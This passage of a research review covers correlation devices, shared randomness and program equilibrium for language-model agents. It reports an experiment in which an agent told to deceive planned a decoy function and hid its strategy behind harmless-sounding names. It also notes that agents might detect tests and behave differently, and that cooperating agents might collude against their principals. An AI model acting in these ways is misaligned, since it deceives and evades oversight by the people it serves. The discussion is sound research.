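while making sure that followers gain nothing by disobeying. For every follower *j*, recommendation $a_j$ and alternative $a_j'$, this requires

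$$\sum_{a_{-j}} D(a_j, a_{-j})\,\big[u_j(a_j, a_{-j}) - u_j(a_j', a_{-j})\big] + t_j(a_j) \;\ge\; 0.$$

These formulas contain no products of unknowns, so linear programming solves the problem efficiently relative to the size of the payoff table. But the table grows quickly. With ten players and two actions each, it has 1,024 outcomes.

A device doesn't help with every problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's results for leaders who may use mixtures, unless the table states otherwise, are:

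| Setting | No correlation device | With a correlation device |
|---|---|---|
| **One follower, no private information** | Efficient | Efficient |
| **Two or more followers, no private information** | NP-hard | Efficient |
| **Follower has private information** | Hard, even with one follower | Hard, even with one follower |
| **Leader has private information** | Efficient with one follower, NP-hard with more | Efficient |
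| **Leader has private information and must choose one fixed action per type** | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The problem in the third row is like that of a shop pricing several items for a customer who will buy only one and whose tastes the shop doesn't know. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the problem is hard even with one follower and a leader who has only one action, so that there is nothing to correlate.

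Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the leader's commitment is completely binding. In practice, a leader who draws the outcome in private may be tempted to replace an unfavourable result. The followers would then need a way to check the draw, such as a random seed that the leader seals beforehand and reveals afterwards.

### What an institution has to supply

An institution that carries out a randomized agreement has to provide an unbiased draw, show it to everyone who must act on it, and enforce the result. In the game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, players who choose their actions after a coin toss need enforcement, because the player assigned to cooperate alone gains 1 by defecting. A court could remove this incentive with a fine of at least 1, or at least 2 if it detects only half of all breaches. It would also need a reliable record of the toss, because the toss determines which player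 was allowed to defect.

According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), such enforcement is often difficult because legal contracts can't cover every situation and are expensive to enforce, while reputation works only if the players are patient and can monitor one another accurately. Whoever provides the draw may also have their own interests. The paper cites research by Akbarpour and Li on auctioneers who exploit the information they receive. Such exploitation makes many standard auction designs unworkable without further commitments. A lottery that the players control jointly, or a public randomness beacon, gives a mediator less opportunity to act on such interests.

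The players also need to see the same result. If Row sees heads and Column sees tails, each believes it is the one to defect, so both defect and get 1. The draw doesn't always have to be public, though, since a mediator's recommendations and a signal shared by punishers may have to stay hidden.

A smart contract is a program that a network of computers stores and runs. It can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention that smart contracts could support conditional commitments. In the example above, each player could deposit more than 1 and get it back only by taking the action the coin assigns. If the actions are payments from money the contract already holds, the contract can make them itself, as Cecile does with the donations. If the actions take place outside the contract, somebody has to report them to it, and the players have to trust that report.

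A smart contract can't generate a fair coin flip by itself, because the computers that run it must all get the same result. It has to take its random numbers from the players or from a beacon. If the players submit sealed seeds, the contract can keep the deposit of anyone who refuses to open theirs. On a public network, everyone can see the contract's code and inputs, which suits a draw that all players must act on but not hidden signals or private information. For private information, DiGiovanni and Clifton mention smart contracts designed to protect privacy.

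Reading a contract's code is not enough if someone can replace it later, a problem that *Conditional Recall* raises for program equilibrium in general. The players also have to check who can change the contract. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects to conditional commitments because revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and different parties' commitments may be incompatible. A contract that only enforces a random draw requires less of the players. They have to agree on what each result means and on the penalty for ignoring it, but they don't have to reveal how they make their other decisions.

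## Applying the results to AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model uses the text the model produces to choose actions, such as sending a message or making a payment. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to donate to other charities, and publishes the system's code. If several charities did this, they would be playing a program game almost literally. Other principals would rather keep their code secret. Trading firms, for example, already let programs act for them, but don't want rivals competing for the same money to know how those programs work.

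Agents that publish their code can use shared randomness only if they can also read or run one another, control the random numbers in any simulation, and interpret the common signal in the same way. Their ability to do this depends on whether the principals submit a model that chooses the action itself or a short program that a model wrote beforehand to choose it.

### Reading another agent

A model that chooses the action itself is hard to read, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why one neural network can't usefully take another's weights as input. The reading network would have to grow to accept them all, and the other network would then have to grow to read the larger one. Many different sets of weights also produce the same behaviour. For example,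 swapping two units inside a network along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the network's output.

Ordinary code is easier to read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested 12 language models on 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, predicting 87.6% correctly. It still got 84.2% right after the researchers replaced the names in the code with random strings, so it did not rely much on descriptive names such as "TitForTat". Some weaker models did well only when they reasoned in writing first, which raised Mistral Small's accuracy from 40.2% to 79.7%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

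The models were significantly less accurate on the 85 programs that use randomness. Reading the code better can't remove all of these errors, because the code alone doesn't determine what such a program will do in a particular run. For example, a program that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round cooperates in all ten rounds about 35% of the time. A reader who also has the program's random numbers can in principle work out whether it will.

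Reading errors matter more when several agents have to respond together. In the pirates game, pirate 1 gets 10 if everyone cooperates. If she defects, she gets 9 if both of the others hire lawyers and 14 if they don't. Suppose each of the other two agents reads her program and has an 88% chance of noticing that it will defect. If their errors are independent, both notice in about 77% of plays, and she averages 10.13, so defecting pays. If they always notice or miss the defection together, she averages only 9.6. (These figures ignore false alarms.)

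Agents that use the same model, instructions and random numbers to read each other's code could make the same errors. A shared random sequence could therefore help agents that read code, as well as agents that simulate one another, provided that the model's output is reproducible.

### Reproducing what a model does

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and its software picks one using pseudorandom numbers, usually generated from a single seed. In principle, the whole system is therefore a deterministic program with random input, like the programs that Cooper and colleagues study. Anyone with the weights, instructions, settings and seed should be able to reproduce its output.

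In practice, rounding can prevent this. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.3 to the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. The chips that run language models split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type of chip, the software version and the number of other requests being processed.

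These differences are tiny, but they can change the next piece of text if the random draw falls very close to the boundary between two options, and everything after it may then differ too. If such a change happened once in 10,000 pieces on average, it would happen at least once in about 39% of runs of 5,000 pieces. The agent might still take the same action, since differently worded reasoning can lead to the same conclusion, but a simulating agent couldn't count on it.

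Principals who run the models themselves can reduce the problem by using identical hardware and software that always adds numbers in the same order, although this may be slower. Principals who use a model through a company's online service usually can't check these details, and the company may change the model between the simulation and the real play.

The correlated bot also needs to remove numbers from the front of the random sequence before passing it on. An ordinary seed setting doesn't allow this, so the model's software would have to read its random numbers from a list the caller supplies. The bot also has to wait for its simulations. With three players, ε = 0.1 and stored results, it runs 27 of them on average. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report that a request to a model typically took between a few seconds and a minute. At a minute each, 27 simulations run one after another would take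 27 minutes per decision.

Finally, a simulation is difficult to hide from an agent that normally searches the web or logs into accounts. Duclaux and colleagues describe a similar weakness in testing an agent from the outside. An agent can behave differently on any input that the tester didn't try, so tests can deter bad behaviour only if the agent can't tell real inputs from test inputs.

Principals can avoid most of these difficulties by having the model write a short program and submitting that instead. The process of writing it can be random, because nobody needs to reproduce it. The finished program is ordinary code that other programs can read, compare or run quickly, and it can take the shared random numbers as an input.

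### Interpreting the signal in the same way

Agents from different developers also need to agree on what the shared signal means. In the game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, two programs might each take heads to mean that its own player defects alone, and tails to mean that the other player does. If neither checks the other's convention, both defect on heads and both cooperate on tails. Each then averages 2, less than the 11/3 it could get with private randomness.

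A language model might detect the mismatch when it reads the other program and rewrite its own program to match. But if both models do this at the same time, the programs swap conventions and still don't match. Both models need to follow the same tie-breaking rule, such as using the convention in whichever program comes first alphabetically.

### Models that write programs for repeated games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had two agents, both using the model Kimi K2, write Python programs for ten successive matches against each other. Each match consisted of ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before writing a program, an agent could see the code its opponent had used in the previous match. The program itself received the opponent's current code as input. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

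They did the same with the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid where one red and one blue coin lie at random positions. A player gets 1 point for picking up either coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

Each agent had one of three instructions: to maximise its score, to do so cooperatively and without deception, or to do so with deception where it helped. All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

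One deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move in the Coin Game and choose the best reply. Its written plan included a decoy function to make the program look like a simple rule for chasing coins. The program it submitted left out the decoy and computed the prediction and best reply openly, in functions with harmless-looking names.

The programs used their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simpler programs that respond to the opponent's past moves, as tit for tat does. The agents still adapted to each other between matches. GPT-4o, another language model, classified only 9.9% of their later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. These results show little about how well such agents would use each other's code in a game played only once, where programs have no past moves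 to respond to.

The researchers then simulated populations in which types of agent that score above average become more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The paper describes these outcomes as approximate program equilibria. But the simulation compares only three instructions, so it doesn't rule out a program that would do better.

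In a separate test, copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, without knowing what the other copy would write. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This suggests that models can write cooperative programs without agreeing on an exact text, though the instructions called for this kind of program and included tit for tat as a suggested fallback.

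The programs did not receive a shared random sequence. They could use Python's random number functions, which are meant to give each program its own numbers. However, two programs running in the same Python process draw from the same generator by default, and either can reset it to a known seed, so an experimenter who wants private randomness has to separate them. In the Coin Game, both programs see where new coins appear and could in principle use these positions as a common signal, but the study didn't test this.

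### Models that respond to an opponent's program

Lin and colleagues instead have the language model, again o4-mini, read the opponent's program and write one in response. The system runs the new program, gives the model any errors and the scores, and has it revise the program. The two players take turns doing this, and the system keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined score.

They tested the method on three games in which two players each choose one of three actions and always get the same payoff. In the Climbing Game, for example, both get 11 if they both choose the first action, but both lose 30 if one chooses the second action instead. The programs quickly reached the best outcome in all three games. Performance was unstable in a harder task, where two agents had to meet at pieces of food on a grid and collect them together. Some of the generated programs also crashed, which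 the theory rules out by assuming that every program chooses an action.

In this method, the model reads the opponent's code while writing its own program, but the finished program does not read it during play. The program therefore can't punish an opponent who switches programs afterwards. In a prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a program that ignores its opponent's code is to defect. The method works in these games because the players want the same thing, so neither gains by deviating from the best outcome.

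Here too, the programs had no shared random signal. One of the games, the Penalty Game, shows how they might have used one. Both players get 10 if one chooses the first action and the other chooses the third, but both lose if they both choose the first or both choose the third. If they had to choose at the same time, a shared coin flip could decide who takes which action. If they take turns, they don't need the coin, because the second player can see what the first has chosen.

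### Agents that know only part of each other's code

Real agents may not have one another's full code but may still know, for instance, that they use models from the same company. To study such cases, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a list of probabilities for what the other program might be. Each program also has a caution level α, and it cooperates only if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α. With α = 0.8, a program that gives them a total probability of 0.75 defects.

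The results are applied to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and a set of eight programs, including FairBot. Information about the other program's identity comes either from how similarly programs behave or from how similar their code is. The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about that identity that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. With information about behaviour and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency level of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, and every simulated population reaches it. Less cautious programs need less transparency. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. Programs with α = 1 cooperate fully only if they can identify each other with certainty.

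With full transparency, the game with eight programs has three groups of equilibria. The players always cooperate in one group and always defect in another. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which each principal chooses at random among three programs, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and receives an average payoff of 1.5. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium. When Duclaux and colleagues used ten programs, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation.

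These results depend on which programs are available, on the rule for using uncertain information, and on how FairBot fares against two of the other programs. The last of these is an open mathematical question because FairBot would have to prove that another program's search for a proof fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same length limit. Duclaux and colleagues assume for their main results that it doesn't. If it does, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

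The proofs about what the programs do when they meet have been checked in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program verifies every step. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. This check removes the need to trust a proof's author, which could be useful if agents are to prove things about each other.

One of these proofs settles what happens when FairBot, the strict program, meets the lenient program and both have the same limit on proof length, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. The lenient program cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects.

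1. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other.
2. The same exchange turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length.
3. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet.
4. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and the lenient program cooperates.

In Howard's game, FairBot would get 3 and the lenient program would get nothing. A strict agent can therefore exploit an agent with the lenient policy, even if neither principal intended it.

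The programs in this study are deterministic, and they too have no shared random signal. Cooperation between agents can also conflict with the interests of the people they serve, for example if one agent is supposed to report another's mistakes.

### Why these experiments could not show the value of a signal

None of the three studies tested a shared random sequence, and their games would have been a poor test of one. In both prisoner's dilemmas, mutual cooperation already gives the highest equal payoffs. The players can also reach every efficient unequal agreement without shared randomness if one always cooperates and the other sometimes defects. In the games of Lin and colleagues, both players want the same outcome, so they don't need to average over several outcomes.

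A better test would use a game like the one with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, where a common coin raises the highest equal payoff from 11/3 to 5. The programs of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner would need only one more input, a list of random numbers. Researchers could give both programs the same list in half of the games and different lists in the other half. In games with three or more players, researchers could also test whether a common list helps programs detect and punish a deviation together.

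### Agreeing on one of many equilibria

Agents that meet all the assumptions still have to agree on an outcome. Many of the payoffs that a folk theorem allows are unfair or wasteful. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. In Oesterheld's version of the game, where each player can take $1 or give the other $3, the first player averages $1.80 and the second $3.40.

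A shared signal makes compromise easier because it lets the players average any two agreements. In the game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, suppose Row wants 7 for itself and 3 for Column, and Column wants the reverse. They can flip a coin to choose between the two proposals, which gives each of them 5 on average. But the signal also makes more agreements possible, so the players have more to disagree about.

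Letting a coin choose between proposals can be wasteful too, because it gives each player a reason to propose something extreme. In Howard's game, a player can demand at most 2.5 while leaving the other with 1. If both make this demand and a coin chooses between them, they average 1.75 each, although mutual cooperation would give them 2 each.

Oesterheld expects that players would in practice often aim for slightly different compromises and punish each other a little, as people do in repeated games, rather than play an exact equilibrium. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study how to limit the damage when players fail to coordinate. In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting:

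| | Second chooses slot 1 | Second chooses slot 2 | Second chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each principal expects the other to submit a program that gives way to a stubborn opponent. Then each does best by submitting a program that always insists on its own favourite slot. The first program chooses slot 1, the second chooses slot 2, and the principals don't meet.

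A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' programs that never leaves anyone worse off, whatever the original programs were, and sometimes leaves someone better off. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct one by letting programs renegotiate:

```
if the other program can also renegotiate
    then work out what our two original programs would do
         if we both propose the same improvement on that outcome
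             then play my part in it
             else play my original program's action
    else run my original program
```

If both assistants propose slot 3 whenever their original programs choose different slots, they get 1 each instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that willingness to renegotiate does not weaken a principal's bargaining position if principals are certain that nobody will punish a program merely for being able to renegotiate. If principals also prefer to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff, they will always choose programs that can renegotiate.

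Under similar assumptions, they prove that each player can expect at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. The players don't have to agree beforehand on a particular improvement. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and each player's lowest payoff from these is 1. Accepting an improvement up to that point doesn't make a player expect a worse deal, however hard the other player bargains.

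The players could do better by using a common coin to choose between slots 1 and 2, which would give each of them 2 on average. But the guarantee would still be 1, because a player could still insist on their favourite slot, and that outcome is efficient. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no higher guarantee is possible in general, even if the programs can renegotiate several times, because each player may believe that the other will give in.

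A safe improvement can itself use a random signal. In another of their examples, two parties would go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both are better off on average, because they avoid the damage that fighting would cause.

The proofs assume that programs can read each other's code exactly and recognise whether another program can renegotiate. Agents built on language models could meet this condition by putting the renegotiation procedure in a short, separate program. But the proofs guarantee each player only its lowest efficient payoff, which is worthless in some games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, it is efficient for one player to cooperate while the other defects, so the lowest efficient payoff is the lone cooperator's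 0. Even if the players consider only individually rational agreements, the lowest is 1, which they would get from mutual defection anyway.
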